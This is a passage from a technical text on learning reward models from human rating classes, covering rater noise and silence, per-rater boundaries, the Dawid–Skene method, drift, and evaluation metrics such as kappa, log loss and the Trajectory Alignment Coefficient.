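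Loftin and colleagues built an algorithm called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) that starts with all moves equally likely to be correct and updates these probabilities after each response. It needs to know the silence rates in advance. A second version, I-SABL, infers them. Once clear rewards and punishments have established the right move in some situations, the algorithm can see whether the trainer tends to be silent after right moves or after wrong ones. In each situation, it then chooses the move with the highest value of

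α (rewards − punishments) + β (silences)

where the brackets hold the number of times each response followed that move. The weight β is positive if silence suggests that a move was right and negative if it suggests the opposite.

In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, people taught a cartoon dog to chase away rats that approached from 12 points around a field. In the first study, SABL learned the complete task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two methods that treat feedback as numbers. SABL ran with equal silence rates and therefore ignored silence, so the result doesn't show that silence is useful. The gain must have come from other differences, such as counting only the trainer's last response to each move, which let people correct a mistaken key press.

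The second study is the better test. Its participants came from dog-training forums, and 26 of them trained at least one dog to the end. I-SABL learned the complete task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. The main difference between the two is that I-SABL can learn from the absence of feedback.

How informative silence is depends on the trainer. In the two studies, trainers mostly rewarded in 125 of 227 sessions, responded to both right and wrong moves in 93, mostly punished in six and rarely responded in three. When Loftin and colleagues later recruited paid online workers for the same kind of task, the workers responded to both right and wrong moves in 446 of 519 sessions. Showing the learner as a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog made little difference. An algorithm would gain little from modelling silence with such workers.

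The same approach extends to rating classes, with one silence rate per class. Suppose a rater leaves 60% of the clips she considers bad unlabelled, but only 10% of the others. A clip with class probabilities of 0.1 (bad), 0.2 and 0.7 then goes unlabelled 15% of the time, and when it does, the chance that she considered it bad rises from 10% to 40%.

Fixed error rates can't describe a trainer whose habits change as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes trainers who gradually stop praising a good action once the agent has adopted it, which saves effort. Silence that meant "wrong" at the start of the session may mean "you know this already" by the end. Trainers may also praise a mediocre action because it is an improvement, then punish the same action later. An algorithm with a fixed error matrix would treat those two labels as contradictory.

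### Adding noise on purpose

Afsharrad and colleagues tested how well the cumulative model withstands bad labels by corrupting between 25% and 100% of the training labels in HelpSteer2's seven-level comparisons. In one series, they moved each corrupted label one level up or down. In the other, they replaced it with a random level, which is the slip process with e equal to the corrupted share. The table gives the average score on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

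| Labels corrupted | Moved one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

The paper says that performance with 25% random labels matches the clean baseline. On RewardBench it fell by about four points, though on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, it stayed level (0.654 clean and 0.655 with noise). The four-point drop may be chance, because the scores for moved labels differ by a similar amount in a direction that noise is unlikely to cause. Moving 75% of the labels gave 0.808, and moving all of them gave 0.846. The declines at 50% and beyond are too large and regular to be chance, and they appear on both benchmarks.

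Random labels do less damage than one might expect, because many of them still favour the right answer by chance. When someone clearly prefers one answer, a random level favours the same answer three times in seven. With 75% random labels, about 57% of the labels for such pairs therefore still favour the right answer and 32% favour the wrong one. The model also had little tendency to memorise the errors. Its fit to the training labels got worse as the noise increased, which would not happen if it were memorising each label. Afsharrad and colleagues did not add a slip term to the loss, so their results don't show how much of the decline it would prevent.

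The results for moved labels are less impressive than they look. Moving a label one level can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but it never reverses a preference. RewardBench measures only which answer scores higher, so its results hardly depend on the information these moves destroy. Labels that would have moved off either end of the scale stayed where they were, so even the 100% setting left some labels unchanged.

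This noise was equally likely to move each label up or down, as in the noise test for R4, so the errors had no consistent direction. Afsharrad and colleagues still call it systematic and conclude that the learned boundaries absorb systematic biases. A rater who always exaggerates, calling every slight preference a strong one, would test that conclusion. The boundaries could probably adapt to her by moving closer to zero. The version the researchers tested could not adapt to a rater who always leans towards the first answer she reads, because its boundaries are symmetric.

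## Raters who use the classes differently

The error models so far describe one rater at a time. When several people rate, the same class can mean different things to different raters, and they may use different numbers of classes.

### A study with free scales

Kharyal and colleagues let the participants in R4's human study choose their own scales and add classes as they rated. Someone who saw a clip worse than one already in the lowest class could add a class below it, such as −1. People used between 4 and 12 classes. The printed averages are 6.22 for Reacher and 6.57 for Hopper, but whole numbers of classes can't produce those averages for the seven people who rated Reacher and the six who rated Hopper. Most people also spread their clips very unevenly across their classes.

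The released dataset includes each rater's raw ratings, along with the clips and their measured returns. Kharyal and colleagues warn against comparing raw ratings across people, since a 3 is the top class for someone who uses 0 to 3 but a low rating for someone who uses 0 to 11.

Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar measured returns. These differences may not all be noise, because the measured return comes from the reward built into the task, and the participants had other instructions. For Reacher, the guidance asked for slow, controlled movement. It also ranked staying at the target for the whole clip above reaching it several times, and reaching it several times above touching it once and leaving. Two clips can have the same total reward even though the arm settles at the target in one and keeps swinging past it in the other. A rater who puts them in different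 classes may be following the guidance.

Showing raters some clips twice would help separate the two explanations. If the spread is noise, they will often change their rating of the same clip. If they are using a criterion that the measured return leaves out, they will mostly give the same rating both times.

Each reward model in this study learned from one person's ratings, so differences between raters could not distort it. Such differences become a risk when a project trains one model on everyone's labels.

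### How pooling can reverse the order

Suppose two raters agree that striding is better than shuffling. The robot's shuffles have a return of 0.55 and its strides 0.7. The strict rater's boundaries are at 0.5 and 0.8, and the lenient rater's at 0.2 and 0.5. Both follow the ordered logit with s = 0.1. The table shows how often each gait gets the label "good".

| Who rates | Shuffle | Stride |
|---|---|---|
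| Strict rater only | 8% | 27% |
| Lenient rater only | 62% | 88% |
| Each rates half of both gaits | 35% | 57% |
| Lenient rates the shuffles, strict the strides | 62% | 27% |

In the last row, the pooled labels favour shuffling, although neither rater prefers it. This can easily happen, for example if one person labels the early clips and a stricter colleague takes over once the robot can walk.

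Rescaling each person's ratings to a common average and spread slightly improved agreement between Kreutzer and colleagues' raters, but it wouldn't solve the problem because the shuffles and the strides would get the same average rating. Assigning clips to raters at random prevents the reversal, but the model would then attribute the difference in strictness to noise and underestimate both raters' precision.

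### Separate boundaries for each rater

A better remedy is to share the reward model and give each rater her own boundaries. In the cumulative model, the chance that rater j picks class i or a lower one becomes

F((B_(j,i+1) − R) / s_j)

The return R of a clip is the same for all raters, but each rater has their own boundaries and noise s_j. The number of boundaries can also differ, so the model can combine ratings from a person who uses four classes with ratings from one who uses twelve.

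Someone with only a few labels gives a poor estimate of her own boundaries. The standard solution, known as shrinkage or partial pooling, is to draw the estimate towards the average of all raters:

estimate = ω × own boundary + (1 − ω) × average boundary

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the boundary between raters, and V is the sampling variance of the estimate from this rater's labels alone, which falls as she labels more clips. If the returns are known and cover the range evenly, V is roughly s/n for a rater with n labels. Suppose s = 0.1, and raters' boundaries for "good" have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If a new rater's labels alone give an estimate of 0.8, the combined estimate is 0.70 with ten labels (ω = 0.5) and 0.78 with 100 labels (ω = 0.91).

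Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested the same weighting on 1,394 people who had scored language-model answers from 0 to 100. A shared reward model's output was converted into each person's scores using a line with its own slope and offset, instead of boundaries. On held-out scores, the typical error was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each person and 23.3 with shrinkage. Most of the gain came from the offsets, since shrinking only these reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 8.6% for shrinking offsets and slopes together.

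Shrinkage began to predict better than the common line at five ratings per person, whereas separate lines without shrinkage needed 20. With about three ratings per person, shrinkage made predictions worse. It also disadvantages unusual raters by moving their estimates towards everyone else's. Raj reports that shrinkage helped 72% of people and hurt 28%, and recommends checking its effect on minority raters, who may also have fewer ratings. Grouping people by demographics could not replace individual estimates. Of six characteristics, only gender detectably affected the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

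There are two reasons not to copy this method directly for rating classes. First, it corrects the scores after the reward model has been trained. A line with a positive slope never changes the order of a person's predicted scores, so it can't repair a model that has learned to score shuffling higher. Raj's reward model avoided that problem because it learned from comparisons, each made by one person. With ratings, the individual boundaries have to be part of the training loss. Second, the method's gain was only 0.5% on the one ordinal dataset in the study, where a formula had predicted 18%. The same formula was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four other datasets. Raj blames the assumption that differences are normally distributed, though one dataset can't establish the cause.

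Another option is to let only the noise differ between people. Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013), in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, gave each annotator a precision and a chance of answering at random, but used the same fixed thresholds for everyone. They note that separate thresholds would leave the scale of the true values undetermined. This is the shift and stretch ambiguity from the cumulative model, and fixing the average boundaries and noise removes it. But if the thresholds are equal, a rater who is always exactly one class too strict looks imprecise, although her labels are consistent.

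### The Dawid–Skene method

Separate boundaries can describe strictness, but not a habit of pressing "neutral". That takes an error matrix, and the previous section estimated one from clips whose class was beyond dispute. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate a matrix for each observer when nobody knows the true answers. Their application was patient histories taken by several doctors. For clips, the method works as follows:

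1. Start with a guess about each clip, such as the share of raters who chose each class.
2. Treat these shares as probabilities of the true class, and use them to estimate each rater's error matrix.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each class for every clip.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. The probability that a clip belongs to a class is proportional to the prior probability of that class, multiplied by each rater's chance of giving the label she gave if the clip belonged to that class.

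Suppose raters A and B are right 80% of the time and divide their errors evenly between the other two classes. C is harsh. She says "neutral" for 60% of good clips, 70% of neutral ones and 5% of bad ones. A calls a clip good, while B and C call it neutral. With equal priors, the calculation is:

| True class | A says good | B says neutral | C says neutral | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
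| Good | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0480 | 0.46 |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0560 | 0.54 |
| Bad | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

The labels from A and B cancel out, and C's label hardly matters because she says "neutral" almost as often for good clips as for neutral ones. If C were as accurate as A and B, the probability of "neutral" would be 0.88 instead of 0.54. A majority vote would label the clip "neutral", but the algorithm counts it as 0.46 of a good clip and 0.54 of a neutral one when it updates the three matrices in the next round of step 2.

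A harsh rater can still be very informative. If C says "good" for 35% of good clips and only 2% of neutral ones, then that label from her favours good over neutral by 17.5 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 for the same label from A. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, note more generally that biased annotators can disagree with everyone and still provide a lot of information about the true label. Labels from someone who answers at random have no effect on the result, because her chance of giving each label is the same whatever the true class. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 crowdsourced labels per item, and collected the data for less than half the cost of the conventional approach with trained annotators.

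### Adding the reward model

The original method gives every clip the same prior. In reward learning, the rating model can instead give each clip its own prior, the predicted class probabilities Q(i). If these are 0.1 for bad, 0.2 for neutral and 0.7 for good, multiplying the products in the table by them and rescaling raises the probability of "good" from 0.46 to 0.75.

*BayesPath* (2026) takes a similar approach to microscope slides. It replaces the shared prior with a model's initial class probabilities for each slide, and estimates the errors of an AI observer that labels the same slide several times. The method recovered the observer's main mistakes, such as labeling heart tissue as muscle, without any true labels.

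The same calculation gives a loss for training the reward model. For each clip, the loss is minus the logarithm of the sum of the products, with Q(i) as the prior. If a clip has only one label, this is the forward correction from the previous section. Errors in the reward model and the error matrices can reinforce each other. If the model wrongly puts a new kind of stride in the neutral band, the raters who call it good will look generous, and their later "good" labels will count for less.

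### Why raters must share clips

The Dawid–Skene method can't work if every clip has only one label and the same prior. A rater who says "neutral" 60% of the time may be cautious, or she may have seen many mediocre clips, and her labels fit both explanations equally well.

With two classes, the method needs at least three raters to label the same clips. Each rater has two unknown error rates, and the share of good clips is also unknown, so with two raters there are five unknowns. Two raters' labels can combine in four ways, and the frequencies of these combinations add up to 1, so they provide only three independent numbers. Three raters provide seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is generally just enough. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) describes proofs for more classes that also rely on the labels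 of three annotators at a time. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) uses pairs, so three people don't have to rate the same item, but it requires further conditions.

Even with enough overlap, we can't tell from the labels alone which class is which, just as we couldn't detect a single rater who reads the scale upside down. The user's guide for Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics, handles this with a prior that favours accurate raters. For three classes, the values suggested in Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models* give an expected accuracy of 79%, and the prior counts as much as about ten labels per class.

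With a reward model, two people don't need to rate the same clip, because the model gives similar clips similar returns. But if one person rates only shuffles and the other only strides, separate class boundaries for each person can offset any difference in return between the gaits, so the labels provide little evidence about which gait is better. The simplest protection is to have everyone rate a common set of clips that covers the whole range.

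Error matrices also need more data than boundaries do. With eight raters and five classes, the error-matrix model has 160 free error rates and four free class shares, while the cumulative model has 32 boundaries and eight noise levels. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) compromises between one shared matrix and a separate matrix for each rater by pulling the individual matrices towards a common one.

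*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the Dawid–Skene model assumes annotators behave the same way throughout and make their errors independently. Borderline clips violate the independence assumption. When a neutral clip is almost good, several raters are likely to call it good, and the model treats their agreement as independent evidence. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which gives each item its own difficulty. The cumulative model handles borderline clips without an extra parameter, because a clip's distance from the boundary already determines how hard it is to classify. It is the better starting point for a few raters who differ mainly in strictness.

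### When standards move

The other assumption, that people behave the same way throughout, fails when a rater's standards rise with the agent's performance. Suppose the robot's typical clip improves from R = 0.5 to 0.7 during a session, while a rater's boundary for "good" rises from 0.5 to 0.7. She calls half the clips good both at the start and at the end. A model with a fixed boundary fits these labels best when its learned rewards show no improvement in the robot.

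R4 lets the classes change during training. It merges its early, finer classes for poor clips and adds a class when a clip falls outside the current range. Kharyal and colleagues connect these changes to "response shift", a term from research on patients' quality of life for how people adjust their internal standards over time.

But changing the classes doesn't correct for drift. In the simulations, the thresholds that remained after a merge kept their old values, so the rater's standards never changed. If a person rates a shuffle "good" on Monday but by Friday reserves "good" for a stride, the two clips are still in the same class. R4's human study doesn't test drift caused by an improving agent either, because participants rated a fixed random sample of clips.

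Adding a class also changes what the older labels mean. Before a rater adds −1, her 0 means "this bad or worse", but afterwards it excludes the worst clips. The cumulative model can represent this by giving each early 0 the combined probability of classes 0 and −1.

One way to model drift directly is to let all of a rater's boundaries shift together over time:

B_(j,i)(t) = B_(j,i) + d_j(t)

A penalty on the squared change in d_j from one batch of labels to the next keeps the shift gradual. But if the robot improves while the rater becomes stricter, the labels can look the same as if neither had changed. The reward model helps tell these cases apart if similar clips appear both early and late, and showing the rater old clips again helps more.

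For example, suppose a rater labels 20 clips with R = 0.6 early in the session and again at the end. With s = 0.1, if her boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected share of "good" labels falls from 73% to 27%. The shift estimated from such a drop is 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.07, so 20 repeated clips are enough to detect a change of this size.

How much drift matters depends on the task. When Raj fitted each person's line to the earlier 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, the error fell by 7.6%, compared with 8.6% under random splits, so most of what the lines captured was stable over time. But those people were scoring chatbot answers, and raters who watch a learner improve may drift more.

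### Is disagreement an error?

Boundaries and error matrices both assume that the clips have one right order. If people want different things from the robot, that assumption is wrong, and removing the disagreement means choosing some people's preferences over others'.

Suppose seven raters care about speed and three about steadiness. The last two columns score bad, neutral and good as 0, 1 and 2.

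| Gait | Seven raters | Three raters | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and wobbly | good | bad | 1.4 | 0 |
| Slow and steady | bad | good | 0.6 | 0 |
| Medium | neutral | neutral | 1.0 | 1 |

If all the clips are like these, the Dawid–Skene method labels the fast, wobbly gait good, as the seven raters do. It also infers that the other three say "bad" when a clip is good, so it counts each "bad" from them as more evidence that the gait is good.

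Averaging also puts the fast gait first, but by a smaller margin. A rule that maximises the rating from the less satisfied group would choose the medium gait. Fitting a separate reward to each group would produce two robots. The labels can't determine which of these approaches to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, lists the same options for language models: an average, a reward for each subgroup, a personal reward or a robust compromise.

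Much of the work on language models treats disagreement between raters mainly as unreliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is and which label is probably correct, and uses both estimates in training. The researchers report better robustness and alignment. However, one of their two datasets did not identify annotators, so they used the position of each annotation instead, which may treat different people as the same annotator.

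Liu and colleagues justify averaging by the "wisdom of the crowd". They cite a competition in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The ox's weight didn't depend on who was guessing, but for preferences they define the target as the opinion of the whole population and treat each annotator as an unbiased draw from it. Small rating studies rarely meet that condition. In R4's study, seven of the eight participants were under 31, and seven named a field of computing or AI as their expertise.

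Averaging also hides how much people disagree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that when raters disagree, pooled preference models shrink the gap between the two answers' rewards. A 60–40 split can mean that everyone finds the answers nearly equal or that two groups have strong, opposite preferences, and the pooled model learns the same small gap in both cases. The paper proposes learning a mean and a variance for each reward. Preferences alone don't determine both, so the method adds two reference points.

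Developers have to decide whether to preserve disagreement among annotators or average it out, and whether to remove an annotator who gives too many unexpected answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons for such decisions, or none.

Showing raters the same clip more than once gives some evidence about why they disagree. A careless rater contradicts her own ratings as well as other people's, while a rater with different priorities repeats her own ratings and differs from others in a consistent way, such as giving low marks to every wobbly gait. The reward model can represent that pattern with a personal term that is added to the shared reward and shrunk towards zero for raters with few labels. This term needs more data than a shift in the rater's class boundaries, because it can change the order of any two clips.

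A rater can be consistently wrong, like the one who never notices a dragging foot. Showing her the same clips again can't reveal the mistake, so someone has to ask her about her ratings.

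## Checking a fitted rating model

When a robot walks badly after training, the cause could be an inconsistent rater, a wrong noise level, or a policy that failed to learn from a good reward. The cause is easier to find if we check the labels first, then the predicted probabilities, and finally the reward and the policy.

### Agreement between labels

Suppose a rater sees 100 clips twice, without being told, and gives these labels:

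| First label | Second: bad | Second: neutral | Second: good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 24 | 5 | 1 |
| Neutral | 5 | 39 | 6 |
| Good | 1 | 6 | 13 |

The rater repeats her label for 76 of the 100 clips, but some of those matches are luck. Labels assigned at random in the same proportions would match on 38 clips on average. Cohen's kappa rescales the agreement so that chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, which gives (0.76 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38) = 0.61.

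Plain kappa treats a switch from bad to good as no worse than a switch from bad to neutral. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

κ = 1 − (average distance between the two labels) / (average distance expected by chance)

The labels in this table are 0.26 classes apart on average, compared with 0.74 expected by chance, so the weighted kappa is 0.65. If all 24 changes had been swaps between bad and good, plain kappa would still be 0.61, but weighted kappa would fall to 0.35. Some researchers square the distances between classes, which gives 0.69 for the same table. A reported kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the weights are also given.

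The same formula works for two people who rate the same clips. Comparing the result with each person's repeatability helps distinguish carelessness from different priorities.

Kappa depends on the mix of clips as well as the rater. If 95% of clips are bad and a rater repeats her good-or-bad label 94% of the time, her kappa is only about 0.37, because chance alone would give 90.5% agreement. Picking the repeated clips from the whole range of quality is therefore better than drawing them at random from an early session.

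A model can predict a rater's verdicts more reliably than she repeats them. In the button-pressing study, the 76% repeat rate was consistent with a rater who gives her usual verdict 86% of the time. A model that always predicted her usual verdict would therefore be right 86% of the time.

### Log loss on held-out labels

The next check is whether the model can predict labels it did not train on. Clips from the same attempt look alike, so they should all go on the same side of the split, as should both showings of a repeated clip. The normalisation and the class boundaries also have to come from the training clips. If RbRL recalculates its boundaries from the held-out labels, its predictions depend partly on the labels used to test them.

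The log loss is the cross-entropy loss averaged over the held-out labels. It needs a baseline, and the natural one is a model that ignores the clip and always predicts the class shares. For shares of 30% bad, 50% neutral and 20% good, this baseline scores

−0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 1.03 nats

A nat, the unit of information for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits. A reward model that scores 1.00 has learned almost nothing about the rater, even if its training loss is far lower.

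The best possible score is usually well above zero. For the blurred rater from the discussion of class counts, with three equal classes and s = 0.1, the true return provides only 0.72 bits (0.50 nats) of information about each label. The baseline is 1.10 nats, so a perfect model would score about 0.60 nats.

A poor log loss may come from k rather than the reward. With three equal classes and k = 1, RbRL's log loss cannot fall below 0.90 on an equal mix of labels, even if it gives every clip the return that minimizes the loss. Refitting k on a separate set of labels, with the returns and boundaries held fixed, helps separate the two problems. If the loss on the remaining labels then drops sharply, the reward was probably better than its original probabilities suggested.

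### Calibration by class

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the rater gives each label. For example, among the held-out clips to which the model gave a probability of "good" between 0.6 and 0.8, the rater should have called about 70% good. The same check applies to other probability ranges and to the other classes.

Each class needs a separate check because errors cancel across classes. If a model overpredicts "good" by ten percentage points, it must underpredict the other classes by ten points in total, so the average signed error over all classes is zero.

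The pattern of errors often points to the cause. If the rater says "good" 80% of the time when the model predicts 95%, and 20% of the time when it predicts 5%, the model is overconfident, probably because k is too high or the model doesn't allow for the rater's slips. With k = 1, the model is underconfident. Given three equal classes, it never assigns any class a probability above 43%, even for the best and worst clips, which a careful rater would label the same way almost every time. RbRL can still train a good policy with a k that fails this check badly.

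Checking calibration takes a lot of labels. In White and colleagues' study, half an hour of rating produced about 420, so holding out a fifth leaves 84 for the check. If 20 of those clips fall in one range of predicted probability, the observed share has a standard error of about ten percentage points. Cross-validation makes better use of the labels by fitting the model five times, leaving out a different fifth each time, and combining the predictions for the clips left out.

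Good calibration isn't enough either, because a baseline that always predicts the class shares is calibrated but doesn't distinguish good clips from bad ones. For RbRL, matching the class shares on the training clips is even weaker evidence, because the method sets its boundaries to produce that match.

### The ranked probability score

Log loss uses only the probability of the recorded class. Suppose the rater calls a clip good, and two models had predicted these probabilities for bad, neutral and good:

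- Model A: 0.1, 0.6, 0.3
- Model B: 0.6, 0.1, 0.3

Both have a log loss of 1.20, although model A expected something much closer to the truth. The ranked probability score captures the difference by comparing running totals:

RPS = (C_1 − O_1)² + … + (C_(n−1) − O_(n−1))²

C_i is the predicted probability of a class below boundary B_i, and O_i is 1 if the recorded class is below that boundary and 0 otherwise. For a clip recorded as good, both O's are 0. Model A's running totals are 0.1 and 0.7, so it scores 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.50. Model B's are 0.6 and 0.7, so it scores 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85. Lower is better. (Some definitions divide by n − 1.)

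If a model puts all its probability on one class, the score is the number of classes by which it missed. As with log loss, the average score is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. If the three classes have shares of 30%, 50% and 20%, a baseline that always predicts those shares has an average score of 0.37.

Log loss is also more sensitive than the RPS to raters' slips. If a rater hits the wrong key and the model gave that label a probability of 0.001, the log loss for that clip is 6.9, while the RPS with three classes can never exceed 2. A handful of slips can therefore determine which model has the lower log loss. When the two scores favor different models, it is worth looking at the few clips with the largest log loss before choosing.

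The RPS often adds little for models that compute every class probability from a single return, because these models rarely predict a split like model B's. It is more useful for models whose probabilities can take any shape, such as language models that rate answers directly.

### Two accuracy figures for one method

Afsharrad and colleagues report very different validation and test accuracy for their symmetric cumulative model, which predicts how strongly people prefer one answer to another on a seven-level scale. The validation curves level off at about 55% exact predictions and 85% within one level, but a table of test results gives 29.7% and 72.5%.

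The curves and the table use the same Llama language model and loss, but the curves come from HelpSteer3 and the table comes from HelpSteer2, with 448 test pairs. The models in the table were trained for five epochs (passes through the data), compared with eight in the main experiments. The paper's introduction gives the 85% as accuracy on held-out data without naming the dataset.

Sampling error is only about two percentage points for 448 pairs, so it can't explain the gap. On HelpSteer3, exact accuracy was about 85% on the training set and 55% on the validation set. On HelpSteer2, it was 60% on the training set and 30% on the test set. Both drops are about 30 points, so the model generalised about equally well but fit the HelpSteer2 training set less well. The difference in data or the shorter training could explain the weaker fit, and the experiments don't separate them.

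Afsharrad and colleagues choose which saved version of a model to use by its accuracy on validation data, which tends to make the validation results slightly too good. For HelpSteer2, 72.5% is the better figure to quote because it comes from a test set that played no part in this choice. They report no such test result for HelpSteer3.

Neither figure comes with a simple baseline. Guessing one of seven levels at random is exactly right 14.3% of the time, however often each level occurs. Two of the three methods with boundaries added afterwards scored lower than that, at 10.9% and 12.9%. They are therefore weak comparisons, and their low scores are consistent with the earlier suspicion that their rewards were on the wrong scale. Accuracy within one level is even harder to interpret without a baseline, because a model that always predicts a tie would be counted as correct on every tie and every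 slight preference.

The average reward gaps on wrongly ranked pairs, 3.83 for the Bradley-Terry model and 0.50 for the symmetric one, don't show that the symmetric model makes milder errors, because they are in different units. The largest gaps were about 20 and 2.5, so the maximum shrank by about the same factor as the average, as we would expect if the main difference were the unit. The number of wrong rankings fell from 433 to 282, and this is the more convincing result because a count doesn't depend on the unit.

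Converting each gap into the probability that the model's formula assigns to the right answer can put the errors on a common scale. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 3.83 in the wrong direction gives the right answer a probability of about 2%. For the symmetric model, the calculation has to use the learned boundaries and leave out ties. The two models' log losses would then be comparable.

### Recovering a known reward

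Held-out labels test the rating model, but the point of the exercise is the reward. With real raters, nobody knows the true reward, so the usual solution is to simulate a rater whose reward is known:

1. Take the simulator's own reward as the truth and calculate the return of each clip.
2. Draw a label for each clip from a rating model with chosen boundaries and a chosen noise level.
3. Fit the reward model to the labels only.
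4. Compare the learned returns with the true ones on new clips.

It makes sense to simulate about as many labels as a person will provide. If the model can't recover the reward from 420 simulated labels, it probably won't recover it from 420 human labels either. The test also catches programming mistakes, such as boundaries that are off by one class.

The learned returns don't have to equal the true ones, since a cumulative model can shift and stretch them. A scatter plot of learned against true returns shows whether the order is right and whether the model has given good clips returns that are too close together. Kharyal and colleagues plot their results this way for three simulated robots.

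The test is too easy if the simulated rater follows exactly the formula that the learner assumes. A better test also draws labels from a different formula, adds slips or lets the boundaries drift, as in the noise tests described earlier. Even then, it only shows how well the method works with errors the researcher thought of.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

To turn the comparison of order into a single number, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares a person's ranking of behaviours with the ranking that a reward function implies, using a statistic known as Kendall's tau-b:

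TAC = (P − D) / √((P + D + X)(P + D + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order.

In their example, a reward function for a self-driving car gives a safe trip a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A driving style that crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward function's ranking of these four options agrees with people's ranking on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

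Rating classes produce many ties, which lower the coefficient even for a perfect reward model. In the ten-clip example from the discussion of boundaries, three clips are rated bad, five neutral and two good, so 14 of the 45 pairs have the same rating. A model that orders the other 31 pairs correctly and gives every clip a different return scores 31/√(31 × 45) = 0.83. Leaving out pairs with the same rating is simpler, and the definition allows this because it accepts partial rankings. Without ties, the coefficient is twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus 1.

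Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping doesn't change it either. This common way of speeding up training adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state. Over an endless run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(first state), which is the same for all behaviours that start in the same state.

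That proof doesn't cover short clips. Over T steps, the added terms sum to γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). Clips cut from the middle of different attempts start and end in different states, so two reward functions with the same best policy can rank them differently. A low coefficient on one-second clips is a reason to look further, preferably at whole attempts from the same starting position, before rejecting the reward.

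The choice of behaviours matters at least as much as their number. If they all come from one narrow region, the coefficient can miss errors elsewhere. Muslimani and colleagues sampled from agents partly trained on different reward functions to get varied behaviour. In their small grid world, where an agent has to find food and water, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated closely with those from 1,200. Twelve may not be enough for a walking robot, which can behave in far more ways.

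In a user study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the grid world. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's performance measure, so it had none of the errors of a human ranking.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder task, in which eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward function for a simulated lunar lander, using preferences that one of the researchers gave by hand. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The control group had only five people and its standard error was also 20 points, so one person's reward must have worked every time and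 the other four essentially never. A second working reward would have roughly doubled the group's landing rate.

The same paper turns the coefficient into a training loss by replacing the count of correct pairs with a smooth function of the difference in return. On three simulated tasks, reward models trained with this loss did at least as well as those trained with cross-entropy. Checking such a model requires new pairs, because a high coefficient on the training pairs only shows that the training loss is low.

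### When order and policy disagree

The most direct test of a learned reward is to train an agent on it and measure the agent's return. Kharyal and colleagues did this in their simulated experiments and also computed the coefficient, which compares the learned reward with the simulator's reward. Their results show how well the coefficient predicts the agent's final return, which is also measured with the simulator's reward. The table covers the two rating methods and three preference methods, QPA, SURF and PEBBLE.

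| Method | Walker: coefficient | Walker: return | Cheetah: coefficient | Cheetah: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0.72 | 737 | 0.60 | 748 |
| QPA | 0.65 | 627 | 0.81 | 502 |
| SURF | 0.54 | 367 | 0.84 | 496 |
| PEBBLE | 0.47 | 246 | 0.88 | 464 |
| RbRL | 0.26 | 77 | 0.02 | 111 |

The two measures give the same ranking of the five methods on the walker, but opposite rankings of the top four on the cheetah. The returns of the three preference methods are too close to rank with confidence, but R4's return is much higher than theirs and its coefficient is much lower.

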